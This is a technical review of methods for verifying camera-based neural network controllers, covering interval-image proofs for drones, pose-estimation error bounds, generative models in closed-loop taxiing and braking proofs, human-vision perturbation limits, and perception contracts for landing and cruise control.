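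Habeeb and colleagues prove that the interval image contains every image the simulated camera could record from the region. It also contains many images the camera could not record from there, because each pixel may vary independently, so two pixels on the same edge can have inconsistent values. α,β-CROWN determines which of the three commands are possible for the interval image, and the program follows all of them. When a path hits an obstacle, the program divides the region into smaller ones and tries again, using invariant regions as a last resort. Given enough time, it therefore always reaches the right answer for the drawn scene.

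The table compares the two methods on flights of 6.5 to 10.5 m, all of which turned out to be safe.

| Scene | Triangle edges | Invariant regions | Interval images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest road | 36 | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Road with obstacles | 636 | 28 minutes | 4.8 hours |
| Buildings | 5,187 | no result | 48 minutes |
| Largest warehouse | 50,376 | no result | 36 hours |
| London street map | 68,400 | no result | 82 hours |
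| Second street map | 95,850 | no result | 76 hours |

The older method got stuck on 13 of the 28 runs that the new one completed. The new method had more trouble with longer flights than with more detailed scenes. On five longer flights, in scenes it had already handled at shorter range, it had found neither a proof nor a collision after 20 hours.

The London result is less impressive than it looks, because the drone would have been safe whatever command the network gave. At each of the 403 regions the program examined there, the verifier could not rule out any of the three commands, yet no path hit an obstacle. Across all the scenes, the interval images ruled out about 36% of the possible commands.

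These guarantees apply to a rendered scene in which nothing moves and the colours never change. Habeeb and colleagues say that triangle models can be reconstructed from real sites, and they cite track tests of a self-driving car in which 62.5% of the runs that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track, and 93.3% of the safe ones stayed safe. That is good agreement for a test programme, but about one in fifteen of the runs that were safe in simulation were unsafe on the track, and a proof about the simulation would not reduce that fraction.

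### An error bound for every camera pose

The most recent geometric work again writes the camera as a network, and uses it to bound the error of a position estimate. Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, describe a flat object of known shape, such as a traffic sign or a runway marking, as a set of polygons. Their *geometric generative model* calculates the black-and-white image of the object for any camera *pose* (three position coordinates and three angles). A pixel belongs to a polygon if it lies on the same side of every edge, which the model checks with the same comparison of absolute values.

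A second network learns to recover the pose from images that the model draws. The researchers then test it on a regular grid of poses and extend the result to all the poses in between:

error ≤ (δ + η)(*L*₁*L*₂ + 1) + ε.

Here ε is the largest error on the grid and η is the grid spacing. *L*₁ limits how fast the image changes as the camera moves, and *L*₂ limits how fast the estimate changes with the image. No network can tell apart two poses that give the same image, so such poses must lie within δ of each other. A plain square, for example, looks the same after a quarter turn, so the permitted angles must exclude one of the two views. If δ and η are both 1 cm, *L*₁*L*₂ is 4 and ε is 3 cm, the error is at most 2 × 5 + 3 = 13 cm.

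There is a gap in the argument, because a black-and-white image does not change at a limited rate. It stays the same while the camera moves a little and then changes by at least one whole pixel at once. Two poses on either side of such a jump can be arbitrarily close together, so no finite *L*₁ exists unless the image never changes at all. The bound can be repaired by counting pixels. If the image at any pose differs from the one at a nearby grid pose in at most *m* pixels, the two images are at most √*m* apart, and

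error ≤ *L*₂√*m* + η + ε.

Someone would then have to derive *m* from the geometry. δ is also less certain than the word "certified" suggests, because Santa Cruz and colleagues estimate it from a sample of poses. The grid takes a lot of computation too. With six coordinates, ten values of each make a million images, and a hundred values of each make a trillion.

This work allows for image errors. If up to 25 pixels are wrong, the bound rises by 5*L*₂ wherever those pixels are, even if they are clustered along one edge, as real sensor errors often are. The guarantee does not hold if a large object is in front of the sign or the overall lighting changes, because these errors exceed the allowance. To handle other objects in the background, the researchers add a filter that first isolates the target. They report that the estimates agreed with the bound on images of a traffic sign from an event-based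 camera, which records changes in brightness.

### Joining an image generator to the controller

Sydney Katz and colleagues argue that an exact formula from state to image often does not exist in complicated real settings, and they trained an image generator for their taxiing aircraft instead. They used a *generative adversarial network*, in which two networks are trained against each other. The generator produces images for a given position and heading, and the second network is trained to distinguish them from the training images. Katz and colleagues took 10,000 training images in the flight simulator X-Plane 11, on a 200 m stretch of runway, at up to 11 m from the centreline and up to 30 degrees from the runway's heading.

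The generator produces only the shrunken greyscale images of 8 × 16 pixels. The originals are colour images of 200 × 360 pixels (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024, *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*), so the reduction takes 216,000 numbers down to 128. Katz and colleagues also shift the pixel values of each small image to average 0.5, which removes any uniform change in brightness before the image reaches the controller.

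Their first generator was still too complex for the available tools, so they trained a smaller one, with four hidden layers of 256 units, to reproduce its images. They also tried training a small generator directly against the opponent, but it produced only images of the runway as it looks between two centreline dashes, a common failure known as *mode collapse*. A proof over those images would have been valid but would not have covered any view of a dash.

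The output of the generator is exactly what the controller takes as input, so the two join into a single network:

(*p*, θ, *z*₁, *z*₂) → 128 pixels → estimated position and heading → steering angle.

Here *p* is the position, θ the heading, and *z*₁ and *z*₂ are two random inputs. To follow the aircraft over time, Katz and colleagues divided the positions and headings into 128 × 128 cells, each about 17 cm by half a degree, and proceeded as follows:

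1. For each cell, the verifier finds the smallest and largest steering angle over all positions, headings and random inputs in it.
2. The equations of motion turn these into a range of next positions and headings. At speed *v* and with a distance *L* between the wheels, *p* changes by *v*Δ*t* sin θ and θ by (*v*/*L*)Δ*t* tan φ in a time step Δ*t*, where φ is the steering angle.
3. Every cell that overlaps this range counts as reachable.
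4. A cell is possibly unsafe if it lies off the runway or if the aircraft can reach a possibly unsafe cell from it. All the other cells are safe.

The controller keeps the aircraft on the runway from any starting position across its width, up to 10 m either side of the centreline, if the heading error is reasonably small. Katz and colleagues present the safe cells as a map and give no percentage. In the undecided cells on the runway, the aircraft is near an edge and points outwards, so it probably has no time to turn back. In a second proof, the aircraft starts anywhere on the runway within 10 degrees of the right heading. After 16 seconds it is in a small area around the centreline, and it stays there.

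### What the random inputs stand for

Position and heading do not fully determine the image. For example, centreline dashes move in and out of view as the aircraft rolls forward. The two random inputs are meant to capture such differences, but nobody specifies which image features they control. The generator learns this during training.

The range of the generator's random inputs therefore defines the admissible perturbation, much as ε does for a pixel-norm ball. In training, each input was equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1. Katz and colleagues found that values near the ends often produced images with odd flaws, so they narrowed the range to −0.8 to 0.8 for the proof. With two inputs, this keeps 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the combinations. They checked that the generator still matched the training images about as well as before, which supports the decision. Unlike a limit on yaw, the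 0.8 limit does not correspond to anything an engineer can measure on the aircraft.

The proof is also pessimistic because it allows the random inputs to take new values at every step. A dash may therefore appear, vanish and reappear in an order that a camera on a rolling aircraft would never record. The proof is still valid, but it is harder to obtain because it must cover these sequences too.

Some changes are outside the generator's range. All the training images come from one stretch of runway, and Katz and colleagues leave other weather and times of day to future work. If the training images include no wet runways, the generator can't be relied on to produce one, whatever its random inputs.

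### Measuring what the generator leaves out

To find out how much of the training data the generator can reproduce, Katz and colleagues devised a *recall metric*. For each training image *o* with state *s*, an optimising verifier finds the closest image that the generator can draw for that state:

*d*(*o*) = min over *z* of ‖G(*z*, *s*) − *o*‖₂.

The metric is the share of training images for which this distance is at most a chosen *r*. The generator with mode collapse scored worse than the other, so the metric detects at least gross omissions. In the better generator's poorest match, the angle of the runway's edge line was slightly shifted, and the state was near the limit of the training range.

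The controller may respond differently to two images even when the distance between them is small. Turning one pixel from black to white gives a distance of 1, and so does changing all 128 pixels by 0.088, or about 22 grey levels. The proof covers the generated image but not the training image near it, for which the controller might give a different answer. Adding a Euclidean ball of radius *r* around every generated image would cover both, and Katz and colleagues propose combining generated images with pixel noise as a next step. The metric compares the generator only with simulator images that it trained on, so it does not measure whether generated or simulator images resemble what a real camera records.

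### Following several steps at once

Cai and colleagues kept the generator and looked for sources of overestimation in the rest of the proof. The earlier method overestimates within each step because it combines the largest heading in a cell with the largest steering angle. These extremes do not occur together, since the controller steers left when the aircraft points too far right. The toy network's bounds were loose for the same reason, because they were computed without accounting for two numbers depending on the same pixel. The earlier method also overestimates between steps, because it counts a whole cell as reachable when a range touches only its corner.

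They dealt with the first problem by adding the equations of motion to the joined network, so that the verifier tracks how the command depends on the state. α,β-CROWN failed at this, apparently because its first rough range for the steering angle went past 90 degrees, where the tangent in the equations becomes infinite. A slower method succeeded by computing the network's outputs exactly. For the second problem they used *unrolling*, which chains two or more copies of the whole loop into one large network and rounds to cells only at the end.

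From a single starting cell, the original method found 55 reachable cells after two steps. The new method found 40 when it handled one step at a time and 25 when it unrolled both together. For the cells the aircraft settles into in the long run, the three analyses gave 661, 383 and 240 respectively, so the original count was 175% larger than the smallest. Analysing every cell with the new method took 51 hours of machine time with single steps and 3,955 hours with two steps unrolled together.

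In Katz and colleagues' aircraft taxiing setup, the extra precision tightens a result they already had. But when Cai and colleagues doubled the width and height of the cells, only the two-step method could still prove that the aircraft stays on the runway.

Their second case is a car that must brake for a stopped vehicle. The generator takes the distance and four random inputs and produces an image of 32 × 32 pixels. The grid has 10,000 cells and covers distances up to 60 m and speeds up to 30 m/s. The table shows how many cells each method proved safe for a controller with convolutional layers.

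| Commands per second | Unsafe in simulation | Proved with 1 step | Proved with 2 steps | Proved with 3 steps | Still undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3,463 | 0 | 384 | 2,669 | 3,868 |
| 10 | 3,521 | 390 | 2,892 | 5,739 | 740 |
| 5 | 3,617 | 2,859 | 5,883 | 6,035 | 348 |

The zero in the first row is an artefact of the grid. A car almost 60 m away and travelling at no more than 0.3 m/s moves at most 1.5 cm in a twentieth of a second, but that may carry it into the next cell, which is 60 cm wide. The method then treats the car as if it could be anywhere in that cell, including at the far side. After 99 such steps, or about five seconds, the method calculates that the car could have hit the obstacle, although the real car would have covered less than 1.5 m.

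Fewer commands per second mean fewer such roundings, so more cells can be proved for the slower controllers, even though they are slightly less safe in simulation. Choosing the control rate by the number of proved cells would therefore select the least safe of the three. Cai and colleagues also verified a version with transformer layers, the first proof of this kind for a closed loop that contains them. At 10 commands per second, the verification left 7.8% of the cells undecided and took about 3,600 machine-hours.

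In training, the braking generator's four random inputs follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, but the proofs limit each input to between −0.01 and 0.01. All four fall within those limits in about four of every billion draws, so the proofs cover little more than one appearance of the scene for each distance. Cai and colleagues say that wider ranges will need more scalable methods, and that safety with the generator does not guarantee safety in the real world.

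### A drawn scene or a trained generator

The methods differ most in what they allow to change while the vehicle stays in one place.

| Method | What can change at a fixed position | What the proof takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Santa Cruz and Shoukry | Nothing | Two runway edges and a perfect black-and-white camera |
| Habeeb and colleagues, both methods | Nothing | Drawn triangles with fixed colours and a camera that never turns |
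| Santa Cruz and colleagues | A limited number of wrong pixels | A flat object of known shape, in full view |
| Katz and colleagues | Two random inputs, within ±0.8 | A generator trained on one stretch of simulated runway |
| Cai and colleagues, braking | Four random inputs, within ±0.01 | A generator of small road images |

Habeeb and colleagues object that proofs with a trained generator give no exact guarantee about the original system. Their own proofs give no exact guarantee about a real drone either, but mistakes are easier to spot in a drawing than in a trained generator. Anyone can compare a drawing with the site and notice a missing tree or a misplaced line. The generator that had lost the centreline dashes still drew plausible runways, and only a comparison with the training images revealed the omission.

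Unlike a drawing, the generator represents variation that nobody has to specify, such as the changing view of the dashes. A drawing of a runway could gain some of that variety from the physical parameters used on recorded images, within limits that can be measured. The drawing already supplies the distance at every pixel, which a realistic model of haze requires.

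## Human eyesight as the limit on perturbations

An engineer who can render haze correctly at every distance must still decide how thick a haze the network has to handle. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) proposes setting such limits by experiment. If a change to an image does not affect people's decisions, it should not affect the network's either.

The network takes over a task that people do now, so it should perform at least as well as they do. Requiring it to find a runway in a picture that looks blank to a pilot would be unfair. But drivers recognise other cars through rain and frost that alter pixels far more than a small pixel-norm ball allows, and a system that can't do the same is worse than the driver it replaces. The limit of human eyesight is also measured, whereas researchers usually choose ε by convention.

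### A score for visible change

Brightening a dark photograph by a fixed amount may reveal a car, while the same brightening may wash out a car in a sunlit one. Hu and colleagues therefore set the limit on what the viewer loses and not on the brightness setting. Their *visual change* score, Δv, combines two existing measures of image quality. Visual signal-to-noise ratio (VSNR) is infinite when a change is too faint to see. Visual information fidelity (VIF) estimates how much information a viewer can extract from the changed image, as a fraction of what the original offers. For an original *x* and a changed image *x*′,

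- Δv(*x*, *x*′) = 0 if VSNR is infinite or VIF is greater than 1
- Δv(*x*, *x*′) = 1 − VIF otherwise.

When a perturbation makes the picture clearer, VIF exceeds 1 and the change is counted as zero. In one example of artificial frost, the measured change is 0.005 for a barely visible layer and 0.71 and 0.96 for two heavier ones.

VIF suits changes that weaken the picture locally or add noise to it, such as blur, dimming and grain, but it does not suit geometric changes. A small turn of the camera moves every edge, and VIF would probably fall as if the picture had lost information, although a person would hardly notice the change. VIF therefore gives no limit for the camera movements discussed earlier.

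### Two requirements

*Correctness-preservation* compares the network's performance *m*, for example its accuracy, on changed and original images:

*m*(changed images with Δv ≤ *t*c) ≥ *m*(original images).

*Prediction-preservation* uses *s*, the share of images that keep the label the network gave to the original:

*s*(changed images with Δv ≤ *t*p) ≥ *s*(images with Δv ≤ ε).

The limits *t*c and *t*p come from experiments with people. Here ε is a very low level of visual change, not a pixel radius, and it provides a realistic target because even a trivial change flips a few labels. Prediction-preservation needs no ground truth, so an engineer could check it on unlabelled recordings.

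A network can satisfy one requirement and fail the other. In an example from Hu and colleagues, a classifier correctly labels one of three photographs and two of six versions with altered brightness, so its accuracy stays at one third. But it fails prediction-preservation because it keeps its original label on only five of the six altered versions, compared with all three of the mildest versions.

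A network that always gives the same answer satisfies both requirements, just as it satisfies local robustness, so a specification would also need a minimum accuracy on the original images.

### Choosing changes from a hazard checklist

To decide which changes to test, Hu and colleagues used a checklist of things that can go wrong in computer vision. Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues compiled the checklist in *CV-HAZOP*, using a risk-analysis method from the chemical industry. They followed light from its source, through the air and off objects, into the camera and the algorithm, and listed 52 parameters along that path, such as the transparency of the air. They combined each parameter with 17 guide words, such as "no", "more", "part of" and "faster", and asked experts what each of the 884 combinations could mean. This took a year and produced 947 hazards. The published list now has 1,470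 entries, according to *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications* (Zendel, 2023).

For a taxiing network, the guide words prompt less obvious perturbations than fog and darkness. "Part of", applied to an object, suggests a partly hidden one, such as a centreline under skid marks. "Where else", applied to light, suggests light from an unexpected direction, such as a low sun. Six programs that estimate depth from pairs of images did worse in areas where Zendel and colleagues had marked a hazard, which is some evidence that the entries describe real difficulties, but not that the list is complete. The entries also give no formula, size or probability, so someone still has to turn "object moves faster than expected" into a range of images.

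Hu and colleagues kept 954 of the 1,470 checklist entries, dropping those about the algorithm, the number of cameras, and time because altering one still image cannot represent them. The entries about time matter for a moving vehicle because they include flickering lights and badly timed exposures. They then took 50 ready-made image transformations from two software collections. Of these, 45 matched a hazard, and 31 of those could vary continuously. Keeping one transformation per checklist entry left eight, so the experiment covers less than 1% of the 954 hazards.

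### How much change people tolerated

About 2,000 people took part through Amazon's crowdwork site. They saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a patch of noise, and chose between "car" and "not car". The short exposure was meant to make the comparison with a network fair. Each transformation had 1,000 pairs of original and changed images. Five people judged each image, and nobody saw two versions of the same image. Across all transformations, this gave 40,000 judgements of changed images and 40,000 of originals.

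The researchers sorted the pairs by Δv, smoothed the results, and looked for the level at which people's performance dropped by a statistically significant amount. The table gives these limits for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures on which they tested only four changes.

| Change | ImageNet, *t*c | ImageNet, *t*p | CIFAR-10, *t*c | CIFAR-10, *t*p |
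|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 | – | – |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | – | – |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Shift in red, green and blue | 0.82 | 0.67 | – | – |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 | – | – |

People could evidently tell a car from other things even when blur had removed nearly all the information that VIF measures. The second decimal place is not very reliable, however. For contrast, people's answers started to change long before their accuracy fell on ImageNet but long after it fell on CIFAR-10, for no obvious reason. The paper's text gives brightness limits of 0.80 and 0.86, which don't match its table.

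The statistical test also makes the limit depend on the size of the experiment. Suppose people recognise 95% of the originals. Leaving the smoothing aside, a group of 125 judgements shows a significant drop once accuracy falls to about 91%, but a group of 25 shows one only at 84%. A smaller experiment therefore tends to produce a higher limit, so the network has to cope with worse images.

### Thirteen networks and no passes

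Hu and colleagues checked 13 image classifiers by drawing random batches of test images, changing them within the human limits, and comparing the results with those for the originals. No network satisfied the requirements with 95% confidence, but the test was nearly impossible to pass.

ResNet50, a widely used classifier, got 99.53% of the original images right and 99.08% of the versions with Gaussian noise. The estimated uncertainty in this difference was 0.61 percentage points, so passing with 95% confidence required accuracy to be 1.645 × 0.61, or about 1 point, *higher* on the noisy images. A perfect score on them would have been only 0.47 points higher. It would also have reduced the uncertainty, but probably not by enough to pass. The uncertainty is the spread between batches of 50 images, so larger batches would reduce it, but more batches would not.

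Within the human limits, the classifiers lost between 0.1 and 0.5 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet and between 0.8 and 8 on CIFAR-10. Even the small losses could matter, because accuracy for a car detector also counts correct "not car" answers. If one picture in a hundred shows a car, a network that misses half of the cars because of frost loses only half a percentage point.

### Comparing whole curves

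In the main follow-up, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, dropped the limit and compared people with networks at every level of visual change from 0 to 1. They used 14 kinds of change, 21 networks and 7,718 participants, who now chose among 16 categories. If *s*h(*v*) and *s*m(*v*) are the accuracies of people and a network at level *v*, their main index is

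1 − ∫ max(0, *s*h(*v*) − *s*m(*v*)) d*v* / ∫ *s*h(*v*) d*v*.

The measure equals 1 when the network is at least as accurate as people at every level of perturbation. A standard network scored 0.52 on images with frost, and brief retraining on about 12,000 images, some of them altered, raised its score to 0.69.

No network matched people's accuracy over the full range, and the gap was widest for blur. The networks date from 2023 or earlier, so the gap may have narrowed since. Under heavy Gaussian noise, above a score of about 0.85, the best three networks were already more accurate than people. A limit based on human eyesight would exclude conditions in which such a network still works. That is acceptable in a minimum requirement but not in a description of what the network can do.

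Shen and colleagues also found that four kinds of noise affected people in much the same way, and so did five kinds of blur. One human limit can therefore serve each group, which reduces the number of experiments needed with people. The networks still need separate tests, because heavy Gaussian noise harmed them more than heavy uniform noise did.

### From recognising cars to steering them

Object detection is a step closer to navigation. Hu, Marsso and colleagues (2023), in *DecompoVision*, split it into finding an object and naming it, so that people can do each part under its own time limit. The precision of the whole task is the product of the two:

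precision(detection) = precision(location) × precision(label, given the location).

If neither factor falls, the product cannot fall, so a detector that meets both partial requirements meets the full one. A detector can also meet the full requirement without meeting both partial ones, because better locations can make up for worse labels. Splitting the task also shows differences that are not visible in the usual score. Two person detectors had the same average precision, 0.39, but one scored 0.77 on the location requirement and 0.84 on the label requirement, while the other scored 0.81 and 0.73. For landing, where the position of the box matters most, the second might be the better choice. The human data cover only frost and brightness, according to the project's page *Human Experiment*.

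Driving researchers have since adopted a simpler version of the idea. For *PerturbationDrive* (2026), three assessors increased the strength of each effect until a person could no longer confidently tell what the driver should do. The strongest of the five permitted levels is just below that point. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) reuses these levels for 41 camera effects. The assessors were at least judging a driving task, but the limit depends on their confidence, and nobody checked whether they would have driven correctly.

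The choice of task matters because a perturbation that severely degrades performance on one task may barely affect another. *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (2025) tested networks that label each pixel of a road scene. Impulse noise (scattered black and white pixels) cut their overlap score from 0.66 to 0.41, and Gaussian noise cut it to 0.43. Yet a driving system in the Udacity simulator completed 96% of its runs under impulse noise and 86% under Gaussian noise. Similarly, the blur limit of 0.98 applies to people who only had to notice a car. A landing system may have to place the runway's corners to within two pixels, and people asked to do that would surely fail with much less blur.

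Drivers and pilots also use more information than a single picture contains. They watch the scene move, remember what was there a second ago, feel the vehicle turn and, in an aircraft, read instruments. A limit measured with stills shown for 200 milliseconds is therefore probably lower than what a driver can handle on the road. It is a fair limit for a network that processes one frame at a time, but too lenient for a system that combines many frames.

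Each new camera or setting needs its own experiment. The limit for frost is 0.84 on ImageNet and 0.61 on CIFAR-10, and Hu and colleagues expect limits to carry over only between similar images, such as road scenes from one area taken with cameras of the same resolution. For a taxiing network that receives 8 × 16 pixels, it is better to show people the full photograph than those pixels, because a pilot would see the full view and the designers chose to reduce the detail.

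A more suitable experiment for taxiing would have pilots steer while watching short clips with increasing levels of frost. The limit would be the highest level at which the data show that the pilots' cross-track error stays within a set tolerance. Using a small experiment would then lower the limit instead of raising it, because there would be less evidence that the pilots can cope.

The averages in both requirements remain a problem. A network that is right on 99% of the originals can pass while failing on the most heavily frosted 1% of images, provided it gets the rest right. On a vehicle, those failures would occur in consecutive frames, because frost stays on the lens. An engineer could instead find the frost settings that keep Δv within the limit for one photograph and use a verifier to check all of them. But the limit describes people's average performance over many photographs, so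 people may also get some of the images within it wrong. A counterexample among those images would not show that the network is worse than a person.

The limit of human eyesight also does not determine which perturbations will occur in operation. A good camera may never produce as much noise as a person can see through, while glare that blinds a pilot may occur every clear evening. When visibility is beyond the human limit, a driver slows down and a pilot breaks off the approach, so the network also needs a requirement for these conditions. Zendel recommends *negative test cases*, in which the correct response is to report a failure. For a landing system, these would include images in which pilots can no longer find the runway, and any confident position estimate would count as an error.

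## Requirements derived from the safety of the whole vehicle

A pilot taxiing through frost may misjudge the distance to the centreline by a metre and still keep the aircraft on the taxiway. The error matters only if it leads the pilot to steer somewhere dangerous. On this view, an output property is worth having only if it keeps the vehicle safe, and engineers should calculate it from the rest of the system instead of picking a tolerance because it sounds strict.

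Anyone can check the requirement "never leave the taxiway" against a plan of the airport, but nobody knows from experience whether a network's estimate may be off by 0.5 m or 2 m. The controller and the equations of motion, which turn an estimation error into a position error, are also the parts engineers know how to analyse. Mitra and colleagues point out that once the estimation errors stay within a known limit, decades of work in control theory and program analysis apply to the rest of the system.

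### A worked tolerance

Let *x* be a vehicle's cross-track error in metres. At each step, the controller removes a fifth of the error that the network reports:

*x*(next) = *x* − 0.2(*x* + *e*) + *w*.

Here *e* is the estimation error, so the estimate is *x* + *e*. The term *w* is a disturbance, such as a gust, of at most 0.4 m in either direction. The vehicle must stay within 5 m of the line.

At 5 m, a perfect estimate brings the vehicle back to 4 m, and the worst gust pushes it out to 4.4 m, which leaves 0.6 m to spare. Each metre of estimation error moves the vehicle by 0.2 m, so the estimate can be at most 3 m too low. A single bound that holds everywhere is therefore 3 m.

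At the centreline there are 4.6 m to spare, enough for an error of 23 m in either direction. Solving for *e* at any position gives

4*x* − 23 ≤ *e* ≤ 4*x* + 23.

| True position | Permitted error | Permitted estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | −23 to 23 m | −23 to 23 m |
| 3 m | −11 to 35 m | −8 to 38 m |
| 4.6 m | −4.6 to 41.4 m | 0 to 46 m |
| 5 m | −3 to 43 m | 2 to 48 m |

A vehicle that starts within 5 m and always gets an estimate in the permitted range is still within 5 m after every step.

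A network fails the uniform 3 m tolerance if its estimate is wrong by 4 m when the vehicle is on the centreline, or if it reports 10 m when the vehicle is 5 m from the centreline. Neither error can take this vehicle out of bounds. A network is dangerous if it underestimates the distance from the centreline when the vehicle is near the edge, but an engineer who retrains it to meet the uniform tolerance may spend most of the effort on other errors.

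The calculated property also passes the earlier tests for an output property. A network that always outputs zero violates it beyond 4.6 m, and twelve gusts in the same direction would carry the vehicle that far. An otherwise perfect estimator with a constant error violates it once the error exceeds 3 m, because the error is an underestimate at one of the two edges.

The calculation sometimes shows that the vehicle would exceed its limit even if the network's estimates were perfect. This happens in the example with a limit of 1.5 m, which was Boeing's main requirement for taxiing. From 1.5 m, the controller brings the vehicle back to 1.2 m, but a gust pushes it out to 1.6 m, so only a different controller or calmer weather would help.

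The figure of 23 m is unrealistic because it relies on the aircraft jumping 5 m sideways in one step, which no aircraft can do. A model with heading, speed and a steering limit would give much smaller numbers, but the tolerance would still vary with position and direction.

### Perception contracts

A *perception contract* generalises the right-hand column of the table. For each true state *s*, it gives a set M(*s*) of permitted estimates, which must meet two conditions:

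- *Conformance*: in every state and all the surroundings considered, the network's estimate lies in M(*s*).
- *Correctness*: the vehicle stays safe whichever estimates from M(*s*) the controller receives.

Together they imply that the vehicle is safe. In the example, M(*x*) = [5*x* − 23, 5*x* + 23] is the largest contract that meets the second condition.

Hsieh, Astorga, Mitra and colleagues developed the idea for lane keeping. They searched for contracts that always satisfied correctness and covered as much of the recorded data as possible. Li, Yang and colleagues instead started from the data in *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) and applied the method to automated landing in a project with an industrial partner.

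Their simulated aircraft descends a 3-degree slope from 2.3 km out. A network finds keypoints on the runway, and a geometric calculation turns these into the aircraft's position, yaw and pitch. The aircraft has to stay inside a series of boxes that shrink towards the touchdown point. The researchers fitted the contract in three steps:

1. Sample true states and lighting conditions, and record the estimate for each.
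2. Fit a function *c*(*s*) that gives the typical estimate in state *s*.
3. Fit a radius *r*(*s*) so that a chosen share of the estimates lies within *r*(*s*) of *c*(*s*).

M(*s*) is then the ball with centre *c*(*s*) and radius *r*(*s*). The centre shifts if the network consistently overestimates at some distance, and the radius grows where the network's estimates are erratic. A uniform error bound cannot adjust in either way, and Mitra and colleagues consider such bounds too restrictive when the surroundings vary a lot.

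To prove safety, a program computes every state the aircraft could reach from a box of starting positions if the controller received any estimate in M(*s*) at each step. If all of these states lie inside the required boxes, the proof is complete. If only some do, the algorithm splits the starting positions, discards lighting conditions in which the estimates were far from the truth, fits a new contract and tries again. If none do, it reports a counterexample.

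Li and colleagues began with ambient light from 0.2 to 1.2, where 1.0 is normal, and with sun angles from about −6 to 34 degrees relative to the runway. After 12 rounds, the algorithm had a set of conditions it could prove safe. The set had an irregular shape that separate limits on light and sun angle could not have described. It excluded most conditions with ambient light below 0.6. With the sun at 14 to 23 degrees, however, landing was provably safe even in ambient light of 0.4 to 0.6, because the sun made up for the dim surroundings. At the same sun angles and nearly normal ambient light, glare hid the keypoints and landing was not provably safe.

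In simulation, all 30 flights under the approved conditions met the requirement, while 8 of 10 flights under the discarded conditions failed it. This is good evidence that the method separates better conditions from worse ones, but 30 successes are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10%.

The proof is weaker than it seems because it assumes that every estimate lies in M(*s*), while the contract covered only 92.4% of the samples. In the 30 test flights, it covered 98.6% of about 30,000 estimates, which leaves about 14 violations per flight. One flight left the region that the program had computed as reachable but stayed within the required boxes. The good results therefore depend partly on the aircraft's ability to recover from isolated errors, an ability that the contract does not describe.

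Li and colleagues chose their sample size using a standard inequality. It requires ln(1000)/(2 × 0.01²), or about 34,500, samples for 99.9% confidence that the true coverage is at most one percentage point below the measured coverage, and they took 40,000. But the inequality applies only to a contract fixed before sampling, and they fitted theirs to the same samples, so a fresh set is needed to support the 99.9% confidence.

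### Why a network verifier cannot check a contract

Mitra and colleagues conclude that verifiers cannot prove perception contracts, because the contracts relate the network's estimate to the vehicle's true state and not to the image. A verifier starts from pixels, and nothing in the network's weights determines which state they came from. For example, two taxiways with different markings might produce the same small image from 1 m and from 3 m off the line. The network would give the same estimate for both, and whether that estimate conforms to the contract depends on where the aircraft was.

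Engineers can still test a contract on images with known positions. They could also use a camera model, R(*s*, *e*), to relate *s* to the image, where *e* now stands for the surroundings. A verifier can then, in principle, check conformance by checking whether *f*(R(*s*, *e*)) ∈ M(*s*), as in the closed-loop proofs with image generators. The result would depend on the camera model.

### Using a contract in reverse

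The true state is also unknown while the vehicle is moving, so a monitor cannot look up M(*s*), but it can identify which states could have produced the estimate it received. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) used this reversed form with a simple controller, and Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, used it to correct a cruise-control system. Their program picks the riskiest of the possible states and gives the controller the values for that state. If the car ahead might be 10 m or 20 m away, the controller acts as if it were 10 m away.

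Miao and colleagues ran 54 simulated scenarios that combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers. All 54 were safe with true positions, but only the nine in clear weather were safe with the networks' estimates. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe and added 2.8% to the average completion time. They traced the remaining 12 failures to violations of conformance, in which the true state was outside the predicted set.

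With the same perception networks, one controller became safe in all 15 of its bad-weather scenarios, another in 12 and the third in 6. Whether a network is good enough therefore depends partly on the controller that uses it.

The method has another weakness for steering. Its safety theorem assumes that a command that keeps the vehicle safe in a riskier state also keeps it safe in a less risky one. Braking for the nearest possible car satisfies this assumption. Steering may not, because a car near the left edge of its lane needs the opposite command from a car near the right edge. If the car might be near either edge, correcting for one could push it over the other.

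### The weakest assumption on the network

In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) derived the requirement for the taxiing network automatically, without data or images. They divided the aircraft's positions and headings into a few ranges and modelled the controller and the aircraft as a system that moves between them. They first checked that, with perfect estimates, the modelled aircraft stays within the limits of 8 m and 35 degrees given earlier. Then they let the estimates take any value, found every sequence that ends with the aircraft exceeding those limits, and excluded those sequences.

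The result is the *weakest assumption*. Within the model, a network keeps the aircraft safe if and only if it satisfies this assumption, so any looser requirement would allow an unsafe network.

With three ranges for position and three for heading, the network has nine possible outputs. When the aircraft is 2.7 to 8 m right of the line and pointing more than about 12 degrees to the right, only three of these outputs are acceptable:

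- in the centre, pointing right
- to the right, pointing straight ahead
- to the right, pointing right

Two of these three are wrong, but all three make the controller turn left. When the aircraft is in the centre and pointing straight ahead, none of the nine outputs leads directly to failure. Like the worked example, the automatic method allows many outputs in the middle and few at the edge.

The calculation took less than a tenth of a second for nine outputs and 82 seconds for 303. The size of the network makes no difference, because the method does not involve analyzing the network. The division into ranges matters more, because the guarantee covers only the model, while the real aircraft moves continuously.

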